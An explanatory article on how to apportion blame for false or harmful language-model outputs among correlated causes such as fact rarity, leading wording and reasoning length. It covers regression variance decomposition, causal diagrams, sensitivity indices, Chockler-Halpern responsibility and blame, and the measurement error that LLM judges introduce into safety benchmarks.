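# Apportioning blame among correlated causes of unsafe model outputs

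## Why correlated causes have no single correct division

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce false statements or harmful advice. Researchers look for factors in the question, the model or the training data that accompany these failures, and they usually find several at once. Apportioning blame means giving each factor a share of the variation in how often a model's answers are false or harmful. Simple arithmetic yields the shares if the factors vary independently, but if they rise and fall together, it leaves a remainder that can't be assigned to any single factor. Any method of producing shares then has to add a convention for dividing that remainder.

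In a typical case, a developer asks a model several thousand factual questions and finds that most of the false answers concern obscure facts, such as the year a village school opened. Many of the same questions are oddly worded and assume some wrong detail, and the model writes hundreds of words of reasoning before answering them. The developer could blame the training data, the wording or the reasoning, with decent evidence for each.

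### How the three factors enter an answer

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again until the answer is complete. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts a huge body of text well. An answer can therefore depend on the trained parameters, the prompt and the tokens already generated.

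Rarity, meaning how rarely the relevant fact appears in the training data, affects outputs through the model's parameters. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* uses the example of a pet's birthday. Unlike spelling, a birthday follows no pattern that a model can learn from enough text, so a model that has not learned the date can only guess. The 2025 research paper of the same name derives a lower bound on false answers from the fraction of such arbitrary facts that appear exactly once in the training data.

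A model may still have encoded a rare fact, though. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. Google's Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from little-visited pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones. The gap was wider for recall. When asked about the encoded facts without that context and with reasoning switched off, the model recalled 63.3% of the rare facts and 84.6% of the popular ones.

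Wording affects the output through the prompt. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up more than 60,000 plausible terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and asked models about them. Gemini 3.6 Flash treated a term as real 6.3% of the time when asked whether it exists and 41.6% of the time when asked what it means. Questions about the term's date of origin also presuppose that it exists, but they drew fabrications only 14.1% of the time, so presupposition is probably not the whole explanation. Jung and Gonen suggest that a question with many possible answers leaves more room to invent. Neutral rewording seems to matter much less. Calderon and colleagues compared near-verbatim and natural phrasings in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. It is therefore worth measuring how leading the wording is, meaning how strongly it suggests a false or harmful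 answer.

Reasoning acts through the text that the model has already written, and it can improve or worsen the answer. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) replaced a model's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on one set of factual questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, so the extra computation helps even when the words have no content. Recalling true related facts while reasoning helped further, but reasoning that contained an invented fact led to a correct answer less often.

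The evidence on sheer length is mixed. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 models and found that longer reasoning often produced more false answers, mainly because the models attempted questions that they had previously declined. For the open model gpt-oss-20b, such questions accounted for 95% of the new false answers on one benchmark. Jung and Gonen tested the same model on their made-up terms and saw fabrication fall when they raised the reasoning setting from low to medium. (They could score only the runs that reached a final answer, and at the higher settings many did not.)

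### How the factors come to occur together

Long reasoning and missing knowledge often occur on the same questions. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested five open models on questions about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia and sorted the facts by whether each model could answer reliably. On the Arabic questions, Gemma-4-12B averaged 1,062 tokens of reasoning for facts it did not know and 561 for facts it knew. For gpt-oss-120B, the averages were 412 and 210. A third model, Qwen3.6-35B, showed no such difference.

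False answers from Gemma and gpt-oss clearly become more common as reasoning gets longer, largely because the models produce longer reasoning when they lack the relevant fact. When Aijaz and colleagues turned up the reasoning setting on gpt-oss-120B, which made its reasoning about 20 times longer, the share of Arabic facts it answered reliably rose from 11.5% to 16.1%. That gain is somewhat overstated, because they had to discard many unfinished runs at the highest setting, but reliability should have fallen if long reasoning were causing the false answers.

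Gekhman and colleagues had the same difficulty with invented facts. Across all questions, 41.4% of the reasoning texts whose facts were all true were followed by correct answers, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Hard questions could cause both the false facts and the wrong answers, so the researchers also compared texts written for the same question. A gap remained in this second comparison, which is the one that bears on whether invented facts cause wrong answers.

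Rarity does not always belong in the cluster of correlated causes. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), where models had to match phrases in medical text to standard codes, a concept's frequency was almost unrelated to how often the models invented a code for it. That frequency was counted in the test collection, which may not reflect how often the concept appears in the training data. Aijaz and colleagues also found only a modest effect of popularity. For Gemma-4-12B, the share of Arabic facts the model did not know fell from 91% among the least-viewed subjects to 82% among the most-viewed. The strength of the correlation among the factors should be measured separately for each model and each set of questions.

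### Variance, correlation and regression

Some questions get false answers nearly every time and others almost never. Variance measures this spread as the average squared distance between each question's falsehood rate and the average rate. Analysts usually standardise their quantities first, subtracting the average from each value and dividing by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. Each standardised quantity has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so analysts can compare factors measured in different units, such as token counts and human ratings.

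Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation, on a scale from −1 to 1. For standardised quantities, it is the average of their product. In the medical coding study, the correlation between a concept's frequency and the rate of invented codes was −0.04, which is almost no relation. Jung and Gonen report a strong correlation of 0.78 between how often models declined to answer about made-up concepts and how often they declined to answer about rare real ones.

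A linear regression writes the outcome Y as a weighted sum of the factors plus an error:

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + ε

When all the variables are standardised, each weight β is a standardised regression coefficient, or beta weight. *Interpreting Multiple Linear Regression* (Nathans, Oswald and Nimon, 2012) describes it as the expected change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when one factor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. The error ε is the part of the outcome that the factors don't account for, and it is uncorrelated with them. R² is the fraction of the outcome's variance that the weighted sum accounts for.

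Suppose now that there are two factors and that they are uncorrelated. The variance of the outcome is then

Var(Y) = β₁² + β₂² + σ²

where σ² is the variance of the error. The explained part falls into two pieces, and each piece contains one factor's coefficient and nothing of the other's. So each factor's share is its squared coefficient. In this situation the coefficient also equals the factor's plain correlation with the outcome, which means that an analyst who squares correlations and an analyst who squares coefficients get the same shares. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, calls the answer here "simple and unique".

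### The term that belongs to neither factor

Let the two factors have correlation ρ. Squaring β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ and averaging now leaves an extra term:

Var(Y) = β₁² + β₂² + 2β₁β₂ρ + σ²

The term 2β₁β₂ρ comes from the correlation between the two factors across questions. If rarity and leading wording both raise the falsehood rate and are uncorrelated, many questions have one without the other, and their rates fall somewhere in the middle. If the factors are positively correlated, more questions have both or neither, so the rates spread further towards the extremes and their variance increases by 2β₁β₂ρ.

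The term is a product, so it vanishes if either coefficient or the correlation is zero. No particular share of it belongs to rarity, just as no particular share of a rectangle's area belongs to its width. Splitting the term in half treats the two factors alike, but so does splitting it in proportion to their squared coefficients, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either rule. The term can also be negative. If people tended to ask about rare facts in especially neutral wording, ρ would be below zero and the two factors together would explain less than β₁² + β₂², so an analyst would have to divide a deduction between them.

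Collecting more questions does not settle how to divide this term, because the division would remain undetermined even if β₁, β₂ and ρ were known exactly. A larger sample does make the estimates of all three more precise, which is useful because collinearity (correlation among the factors strong enough to make their separate contributions hard to distinguish) makes the coefficient estimates unstable.

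### An invented dataset

A small invented dataset illustrates the problem and is reused in all the later calculations. The outcome is the falsehood rate for each question, which is the fraction of false answers a model gives when asked that question many times. The factors are rarity, leading wording and reasoning length (the number of tokens the model writes before its answer). The outcome and all three factors are standardised.

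| Factor | Correlation with rarity | Correlation with leading wording | Correlation with reasoning length | Coefficient β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Leading wording | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Reasoning length | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |

The zero means that, among questions of equal rarity and equally leading wording, longer reasoning goes with neither more nor fewer false answers. Every term that contains the coefficient of reasoning length drops out of the variance formula, so the explained variance is

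R² = 0.5² + 0.3² + 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.15 = 0.49

The three factors together account for 49% of the variance in the falsehood rate. Almost a third of that, 15 percentage points, comes from the mixed term of rarity and leading wording.

An analyst might try to avoid the mixed term by asking how much each factor explains when it is the only one in the regression. That quantity is the square of its correlation with the outcome. The correlation itself is the factor's own coefficient plus, for each other factor, that factor's coefficient multiplied by the correlation between the two:

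- Rarity: 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, and 0.65² = 0.4225.
- Leading wording: 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55, and 0.55² = 0.3025.
- Reasoning length: 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.52, and 0.52² = 0.2704.

The three figures add up to 0.9954, about twice the 0.49 that the factors explain together. Reporting them as shares would attribute less than 1% of the variance in the falsehood rate to other influences, which actually account for 51%.

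The excess comes from counting the same contributions more than once. Rarity's 0.4225 consists of its own 0.25, the whole mixed term of 0.15, and 0.0225 that comes from leading wording, which rarity partly predicts. The 0.3025 for leading wording consists of its own 0.09, the whole mixed term again, and 0.0625 that comes from rarity. So the sum counts the mixed term twice. The 0.2704 for reasoning length is all duplication, because that factor adds nothing once the other two are in the regression.

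*Tools to support interpreting multiple regression in the face of multicollinearity* (2012) warns about this kind of double counting but overstates it by claiming that the squared correlations of correlated factors add up to more than 1. Here the sum is just below 1. Nathans and colleagues make the safer claim that the sum will generally exceed R², though there are exceptions when the mixed term is negative.

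Reasoning length also shows how much a coefficient depends on which other variables are in the regression, a pitfall that Penn State's *Multicollinearity & Other Regression Pitfalls* lists first. When reasoning length is the only predictor, its coefficient is 0.52, and a developer who had measured nothing else would have good statistical grounds for suspecting it. When rarity and leading wording are added, its coefficient is 0, though both numbers correctly describe the same data.

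Another natural idea is to add the factors one at a time and credit each with the increase in R². The credit then depends on the order. Leaving out reasoning length, which has nothing to add, the two possible orders give:

| Order of entry | Credit to rarity | Credit to leading wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity first | 0.4225 | 0.0675 | 0.49 |
| Leading wording first | 0.1875 | 0.3025 | 0.49 |

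Grömping shows that whichever factor enters first gets credit for the entire mixed term and a little of the other factor's own contribution. Rarity looks more than six times as important as leading wording in one order and clearly less important in the other. The regression equation has no order, so the data cannot determine which row to use. Two established methods average over the possible orders, LMG with equal weights and PMVD with weights that depend on the data.

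Venn diagrams, which are often used in teaching to show shared variance as the overlap between circles, are of limited help. O'Brien (2018), in *A consistent and general modified Venn diagram approach*, points out that they work for two variables but break down with three. Even if each pair of circles overlaps by the right amount, the area of the third circle covered by the other two often doesn't match the variance those two variables explain in the third. This problem can affect even a diagram of just rarity, leading wording and the outcome, since those are three variables.

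Researchers disagree about what to do next. The social psychologist David Kenny holds that it generally makes "no scientific sense" to speak of the variance due to one predictor, because that figure depends on the order of entry and on the correlations among predictors. Grömping agrees that it depends on these things, but notes that people who commission analyses keep asking for a division, and she would rather give them one with known properties. Nathans and colleagues see no single right way to interpret a regression. They recommend reporting several measures and naming each one, because "importance" has no meaning until the analyst says how it is measured.

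## Choosing the question that the shares must answer

The right measure of importance depends on the decision it will inform. Someone with the invented dataset might want to know which factors predict false answers, which inputs a fitted predictor uses, which change would make false answers less common, or who or what is responsible for a particular false answer. A factor such as reasoning length can matter for one of these questions and be irrelevant to another.

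Prediction is enough if a developer can have people check only a tenth of the model's answers and must decide which tenth. Reasoning length is a useful guide here when it is the only factor on record, and it takes almost no effort to collect. The developer doesn't need to know why long reasoning goes with false answers to make this decision.

Suppose the developer then turns the regression on all three factors into a risk score and wants to know whether the score would still work without one of its inputs. The developer can answer this by reading the formula. The coefficient on reasoning length is zero, so the developer can stop supplying that input.

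The developer could add documents on obscure subjects to the training data, rewrite the prompts or limit the model's reasoning. Choosing among these remedies requires predicting how each would change the falsehood rate. The regression describes questions with nothing altered, so it supports such predictions only when combined with assumptions about what causes what.

People ask who is responsible for a particular output after something has gone wrong, for example when a customer has acted on a false answer and a company must decide whether to pay compensation. The system's average behaviour over thousands of questions doesn't settle such a case. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) sets out a legal framework for dividing responsibility among a system's investors, developers, deployers and users. It treats frequency and gravity as separate legal matters, so even a single case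 counts.

### Two causal diagrams that imply the same regression

Grömping uses two diagrams to show that a regression coefficient of zero doesn't reveal whether a factor influences the outcome. Each diagram has three factors, X₁, X₂ and X₃, and an outcome, with arrows for direct causal influence. All three factors influence the outcome in both diagrams, but X₁ also influences the other two factors in the first, while X₂ does so in the second. If every relation is linear, both diagrams lead to the same regression equation. Grömping then deletes the arrow from X₁ to the outcome, and the coefficient of X₁ becomes zero in both. X₁ still influences the outcome through the other factors in the first diagram, but it has no influence in the second, where it is only a result of X₂.

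The invented dataset fits the version in which reasoning length, the factor with the zero coefficient, has no influence. In that version, rarity both lengthens reasoning and raises the falsehood rate. This makes rarity a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. The correlation of 0.4 between reasoning length and leading wording also fits, because it equals 0.8 × 0.5, the value to expect if rarity were their only connection.

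In the alternative case, rarity makes the reasoning longer, and the length causes the error. A model that lacks a fact might write many paragraphs trying to find it, invent a detail and base its answer on that. Reasoning length is then a mediator, a variable through which rarity affects the outcome.

The direct effect of a factor is the change in the outcome when the factor rises by one standard deviation and every mediator stays fixed. The total effect also includes the change that passes through the mediators. Suppose, leaving out leading wording, that reasoning length correlates 0.8 with rarity and has a coefficient of 0.6, while rarity has a coefficient of 0. The direct effect of rarity on the falsehood rate is then 0. Its total effect is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, because reasoning length rises by 0.8 of a standard deviation when rarity rises by one.

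The table sets this case beside its mirror image, in which rarity has the coefficient of 0.6 and length has the zero.

| | Length does nothing | Length causes the error |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of rarity | 0.6 | 0 |
| Coefficient of reasoning length | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total effect of rarity | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Total effect of reasoning length | 0 | 0.6 |

The two regressions differ only in the factors' names. In both, one factor has a coefficient of 0.6, the other has a coefficient of 0, and the correlation between them is 0.8. But the factor with the zero coefficient has no effect in one case and an effect of 0.48 in the other.

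The names help because they tell us which variable comes first. Training ends before the model starts to reason about a question, so long reasoning can't make a fact rare. A zero for length therefore suggests that length has no effect, provided that no unmeasured confounder is hiding one, but a zero for rarity doesn't rule out a large effect through length. This matters to a developer considering holding reasoning to a constant length. The change will leave the falsehood rate as it was if length has no effect, but if length causes the error, it will remove 36% of the variance and rarity will no longer make any difference.

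Timing does not settle how rarity and leading wording are related. People who ask about obscure subjects may half-remember the details and put wrong ones into their questions. In that case, rarity causes leading wording, and the total effect of rarity in the original three-factor dataset is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. Alternatively, the people who wrote the questions may have liked both obscure facts and loaded phrasing. That preference would be a confounder, and the total effect of rarity would be only 0.5, even though the correlations and coefficients would be the same.

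Researchers also look for mediators inside language models. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) describes running a model on a harmful prompt while replacing one internal component's activity with activity recorded during a harmless prompt. The resulting shift in next-token probabilities towards those of the harmless run measures the component's indirect effect, which is the part of the prompt's influence that passes through it. This method changes the mediator directly, whereas the 0.48 above is a product of coefficients and is correct only if the diagram is correct.

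### Learning a factor's value and setting it

Engineers have met a similar ambiguity in sensitivity analysis, which traces the uncertainty in a computer simulation's output back to its uncertain inputs. In *Sensitivity Analysis in Practice*, Saltelli, Tarantola and colleagues (2004) distinguish several "settings", or precisely stated aims, and match a measure to each.

In the factor-prioritisation setting, the aim is to find the input that an analyst should pin down first to reduce the output's variance as much as possible. Nobody knows the input's true value in advance, so the measure averages over all the values it might have. The result is the first-order index:

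Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average output among cases with a given value of Xᵢ. The index is the fraction of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned Xᵢ.

The factor-fixing setting has the opposite purpose, which is to find inputs that the analyst can safely ignore by setting them to any value in their range. Its measure is the total index, the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew every input except Xᵢ:

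Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The two indices are equal when the inputs are independent and their effects are additive. Correlation between the inputs makes the indices differ. The figures below are for the risk score from the invented dataset, 0.5 × rarity + 0.3 × leading wording, assuming the factors are jointly normal.

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
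| Rarity | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Leading wording | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Reasoning length | 0.55 | 0 |

The score doesn't use the length of the model's reasoning, but learning that length would still remove 55% of the uncertainty about the score, because long reasoning is a sign of a rare fact. This correlation also makes the total index of rarity low, since anyone who knows the reasoning length and the wording can already guess the rarity fairly well.

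Correlation changes the meaning of prioritisation because learning one input also reveals something about the others. Saltelli and colleagues give the example of an output that is the sum of three inputs with equal variance. When the inputs are independent, each has a first-order index of one third. When the second input has a correlation of 0.7 with each of the other two, and those two have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the second input's index rises to about 0.95, even though the formula for the output is unchanged.

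Correlation changes factor fixing too. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) notes that total indices can shrink towards zero as correlations approach one. An input with a large coefficient can then look dispensable only because another input nearly duplicates it. The analyst does not need to know its value, since the duplicate supplies the same information, but setting it to an arbitrary number in the formula can still change the output. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, therefore restate the setting so that the analyst fixes one input and draws the others from the values that tend to accompany it.

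Specialists disagree about whether the first-order index is still the right guide to prioritisation when inputs are correlated. Saltelli and colleagues hold that it is, whatever the pattern of correlation. Iooss and Prieur say that Sobol' indices, which include both measures above, no longer answer the question directly. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) considers Sobol' indices together with Shapley effects, which average an input's contribution over every order of entry, as LMG does in a regression. In one of its simple linear examples, even using both failed to identify the input to prioritise.

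The first-order index is correct by definition if "fixing" an input means learning its value. If it means holding it constant while the other inputs vary as before, the index gives the input credit for changes that won't happen. For example, finding that the model reasoned briefly gives a developer some evidence that the fact was common, but ordering the model to be brief does not make the fact more common.

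The simplest case that Iooss and Prieur analyse is a formula that copies one input and ignores another. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two, the ignored input has a first-order index of 0.64, a Shapley effect of 0.32 and a total index of 0. Only the zero answers the question of what the formula uses. (Statisticians dispute whether a method for dividing variance should always give such a factor nothing, a requirement called exclusion.)

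### Responsibility for one output

Variance describes a collection of outputs, not a single output. In the invented dataset, rarity has the larger coefficient and the larger correlation with the falsehood rate. But if a question has average rarity and its wording is two standard deviations more leading than average, its predicted falsehood rate is 0.6 standard deviations above average, and the wording accounts for all of that difference.

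A factor can also contribute to every false answer yet have no share of the variance. If a company's instructions forbid the model from admitting ignorance, they may contribute each time it invents something. But they are the same for every question, so they explain none of the differences between questions.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure for single events. They start from the familiar test that A caused B if B would not have happened without A. That test breaks down when an outcome has more support than it needs. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result, so by this test no vote caused the victory. Chockler and Halpern therefore also consider what would follow from one vote if some of the others had been different. A cause's degree of responsibility is

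1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the cause becomes decisive. In a 6–5 election, every vote for the winner is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. In the 11–0 election, five other votes must switch before one more would change the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

The same count works for a false answer. Suppose a user asks why a village school closed in 1962, when it closed in 1971, and the model, which never encoded the true date, repeats the wrong year. The model would have guessed wrong even if the question had been worded neutrally, and it would have gone along with the user even if it had encoded the date. The missing fact becomes decisive only after one other change, to the wording, so k is 1 and the missing fact's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The wording's degree is also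 1/2, for the same reason.

These two degrees are not shares, even though they happen to add up to 1. If the error had required both the missing fact and the misleading question, correcting either one would have prevented it, so each would have a degree of 1, for a total of 2. *AUDITA* (2026), which applies the measure to harm caused by groups of AI agents, makes the same point about its own results. It also marks any agent that only relayed another's message faithfully, so that an investigator can distinguish the origin of a harmful command from the route it took.

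The measure depends only on the smallest number of changes, so it doesn't reflect how many different ways a factor could matter. Suppose that preventing an error would have required supplying the missing fact and using either neutral wording or shorter reasoning. All three factors have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, even though the missing fact is part of both solutions. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticises the measure for this and instead averages each participant's contribution over every order, as Shapley effects do. In this example, the missing fact gets 2/3 and the other two factors get 1/6 each. These averages are better for dividing a fixed sum, such as compensation, but the degree of responsibility has the advantage of being comparable between incidents.

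Both methods depend on the causal model the analyst writes down. Chockler and Halpern describe two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks accurately at a bottle. If the causal model records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, each throw has a degree of 1/2. If it also records that Suzy's rock arrived first, Billy's throw is not a cause. Suzy's degree is then either 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the analyst considers cases where Billy's accurate throw misses. An investigator of the school answer would face a similar choice about how much of the language model's reasoning to include in the causal model.

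Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure agrees qualitatively with how people assign responsibility. But it can't fully explain their judgments, because it takes no account of who is acting. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people about chains of events in which a human and an AI system contributed to harm. When the researchers swapped the two roles, participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause, even for the same action. Participants also rated the developer as highly causal despite its distance from the harm. This reduced the responsibility they assigned to the user but not to the AI.

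### What the agent knew

Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that the agent should have expected, given what it believed before acting. To calculate it, one lists the situations the agent considered possible, multiplies the degree of responsibility in each by that situation's probability, and adds the results.

Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0. But if each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

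The same method applies to a developer's decision to release a model without documents on village schools. If the developer thought there was a 20% chance that this omission alone would be decisive for a false answer, a 30% chance that the omission and a misleading question would each be sufficient, and a 50% chance that the omission would play no part, the degree of blame is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35. Because blame depends on beliefs, the rarity of a fact can have a degree of responsibility but not a degree of blame.

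The answer changes if we ask what the agent should have believed. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effects. If the doctor had no idea the side effects existed, the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer could reply that the medical literature describes them and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high relative to that better-informed state. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* takes a similar position on AI. If a party had no specific intent to produce an output, its culpability depends on what it knew or should have known.

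Chockler and Halpern do not offer either quantity as a measure of moral responsibility. Their definitions leave out the agent's intentions and the available alternatives, and a moral judgement would need both.

### Whether relative importance is worth computing

Some statisticians think the whole exercise has little value. A. S. C. Ehrenberg published a short article called "The Unimportance of Relative Importance" in 1990, and John Stufken and Ronald Christensen expressed reservations in 1992. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, summarises the recurring complaint that these methods are "atheoretical or unimportant".

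The two causal diagrams support the charge that divisions of R² lack theory, since a division comes out the same whichever diagram is true. The shares also depend on which questions happened to be in the test. If a new set of questions had half the spread in rarity but was otherwise similar, rarity's own term in the explained variance would fall from 0.25 to 0.0625, below the 0.09 for leading wording, even though the language model was the same.

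The political scientist Christopher Achen, whose 1982 book Grömping discusses, supports the charge of unimportance. Achen distinguished the effect of changing a factor by one unit, the factor's contribution to the average level of the outcome, and its contribution to the spread. He thought that people did not usually want to know about the spread. This applies to a developer who wants fewer false answers, because the aim is to lower the average falsehood rate, and a remedy that lowered it equally for every question would leave the spread unchanged.

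Grömping concedes much of this. In her 2007 paper, she writes that a detailed causal model based on theory is far more useful than a simple assessment of relative importance. She adds that an intervention based on the shares may change the correlations among the factors as well as the factor it targets, with unexpected results. But she argues that analysts often have no agreed causal model, and that factors with large shares are then natural candidates for anyone trying to influence the outcome. In her later review, she recommends the methods for a crude assessment where good theory is lacking, and predicts that statisticians will never agree on a unique division among correlated factors.

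That defence is stronger for some factors than for others. A developer can rewrite a prompt or change the reasoning setting and see what happens, so they have little need for shares to guide either change. Changing how rare a fact is in the training data means training a model again, which is expensive, so a rough indication of whether it would be worthwhile has some value.

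## Measuring the factors and checking whether they can be separated

Dividing the variance among factors starts with a table that has one row per question or answer, one column for the outcome, and one column for each factor. The values in the invented dataset are exact, but in a real study another language model usually grades the answers, page views often serve as a proxy for rarity, and someone has to decide which prompts count as leading. Errors in these measurements change each factor's share of the variance, and how the shares change depends on which column contains the errors.

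### The outcome and its judge

Few developers can pay people to read thousands of answers, so most safety tests use a judge, a second language model that labels each answer as harmful or safe, or as true or false. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured how much the judge affects results on AILuminate, a safety benchmark covering 12 kinds of hazard. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, gave 141 usable responses to 36 of the benchmark's prompts. Three judge models then scored the responses under several wordings of the judging instructions.

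| Source of variance in the average score | Share |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Response-by-judge interaction | 16.7% |
| Instruction-by-judge interaction | 12.4% |
| Wording of the instructions alone | under 0.5% |

The response-by-judge interaction is the disagreement about particular responses that remains after accounting for how strict each judge is in general. All the judges scored the same responses, so the sources are uncorrelated by design and their shares can be calculated without a convention for dividing a mixed term.

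The percentages describe the variance of the benchmark's average score, not of single labels. Random differences between repeated judgements mostly cancel over 141 responses, but a strict judge scores every response strictly, which shifts the average. The three judge-related terms account for 73% of the variance, and for between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one judge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam scored by an answer key rather than a judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance.

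Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the judge model fixed and varied its instructions. Six models each answered the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4-6 judged every answer under 12 sets of instructions. The instructions asked for either a claim-by-claim assessment or one overall verdict, and they either gave the judge an expert persona or did not. Zhang wrote three versions of each of these four combinations, all with the same definition of harm.

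The measured harmful rate of DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 percentage points. Most of this came from surface phrasing, since rewording the same combination changed the rate by as much as 20.1 points. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only 2.1 points. The safest and least safe models ranked the same under all 12 sets of instructions, but some models in between changed order. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which instructions were most accurate.

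Messing found almost no effect of wording alone, which seems to contradict this. Messing's figure is probably low because it averages over three judges. The 12.4% for the instruction-by-judge interaction means that a rewording can make one judge stricter and another more lenient, and averaging partly cancels these changes. Zhang used a single judge, so this cancellation could not occur.

A judge that was equally strict about everything would barely affect the division of blame, which depends on differences between questions. But Zhang's rewordings of the judge's instructions moved the harmful rate by up to 39.6 points for copyright requests and not at all for harassment. If leading prompts were common among the copyright requests, the share of blame assigned to leading wording would depend on how the judge's instructions were phrased. Using several judges helps. In Messing's projections,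 scoring the same responses with three judges and three sets of instructions roughly halved the standard error (the typical random error in an estimate) at nine times the cost of a single pass. The full design cost 120 times as much as a single pass and reduced the error by only another 5%.

Sometimes a grading method directly penalises one of the factors. *ROUGE*, an older automatic measure, scores an answer by its word overlap with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answers longer than 100 tokens consistently fell below the usual ROUGE pass mark, whether or not they were correct. A regression on such scores would attribute a large share of the falsehoods to length even if the long answers were all true. Three people also assessed 200 answers for the study, selected to include many on which ROUGE and a language-model judge disagreed. The agreement score with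 the human verdicts was 0.723 for the language-model judge and 0.142 for ROUGE.

Researchers also need a rule for counting refusals. *The Illusion of Progress* counted them as hallucinations. Zhao and colleagues counted them separately, which let them trace the extra false answers under longer reasoning mainly to questions that the models had declined under shorter reasoning. If they had counted refusals as failures, those questions would have been failures at both settings, and longer reasoning would have looked far less harmful.

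### Rarity

The most direct way to measure rarity is to count how often something occurs in the training text. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) could count words exactly because they trained four small models themselves. The logarithm of a word's frequency accounted for 91% to 94% of the variance in how early the models learned it, compared with about 1% for children. Facts are harder to count than words because a text can state the same fact in many ways.

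Researchers who did not train the model can still count phrases if its training text is public. Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, used infini-gram, a search tool for very large text collections, to count phrases such as "pick up". They had to use an older version of the collection used to train their main model, OLMo-3 7B. The counts ran from 2 to more than 100 million. Analysts take logarithms of such counts so that a few very common phrases don't dominate the regression.

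Most commercial developers do not publish their training text, so researchers often use Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a subject appears in it. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) used monthly views to sort 12,293 factual prompts by the popularity of their subjects. They also divided false answers into two kinds. For each false answer, they blocked the flow of information inside the model from the subject's name to the point where the answer begins, and measured how far the next-token probabilities shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the answer as relying on something the model associated with the subject, and if it was smaller, as having little to do with the subject.

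The results for LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, were:

| | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| False, little reliance on the subject | 94% | 34% |
| False, driven by an association | 1% | 14% |

As subjects became less rare, falsehoods overall fell from 95% to 48%, but those driven by an association became much more common. A typical example is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that texts often mention with him. Rarity would therefore have a positive coefficient in a regression on all falsehoods and a negative one in a regression on association-driven falsehoods. If an analyst pools the two kinds, the coefficient depends on their mix. That mix may differ between a benchmark and questions from ordinary users, who ask a lot about famous subjects.

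The Obama example also shows that page views measure how popular the subject is rather than how often the training text states the fact. Page views don't measure how strongly a wrong answer competes with the right one. Experiments that manipulate or match frequency avoid some of these problems.

### Leading wording

An analyst can measure wording by scoring each prompt on a list of features, such as false presuppositions or emotive words. *Persuasion Index* (2026) scores arguments in a similar way, using 55 features grouped into 15 dimensions. Longer arguments had more matches across the whole framework, so the scores partly measured length. A count of loaded phrases in prompts would also partly measure length, and the analyst might then blame leading wording for an effect of prompt length.

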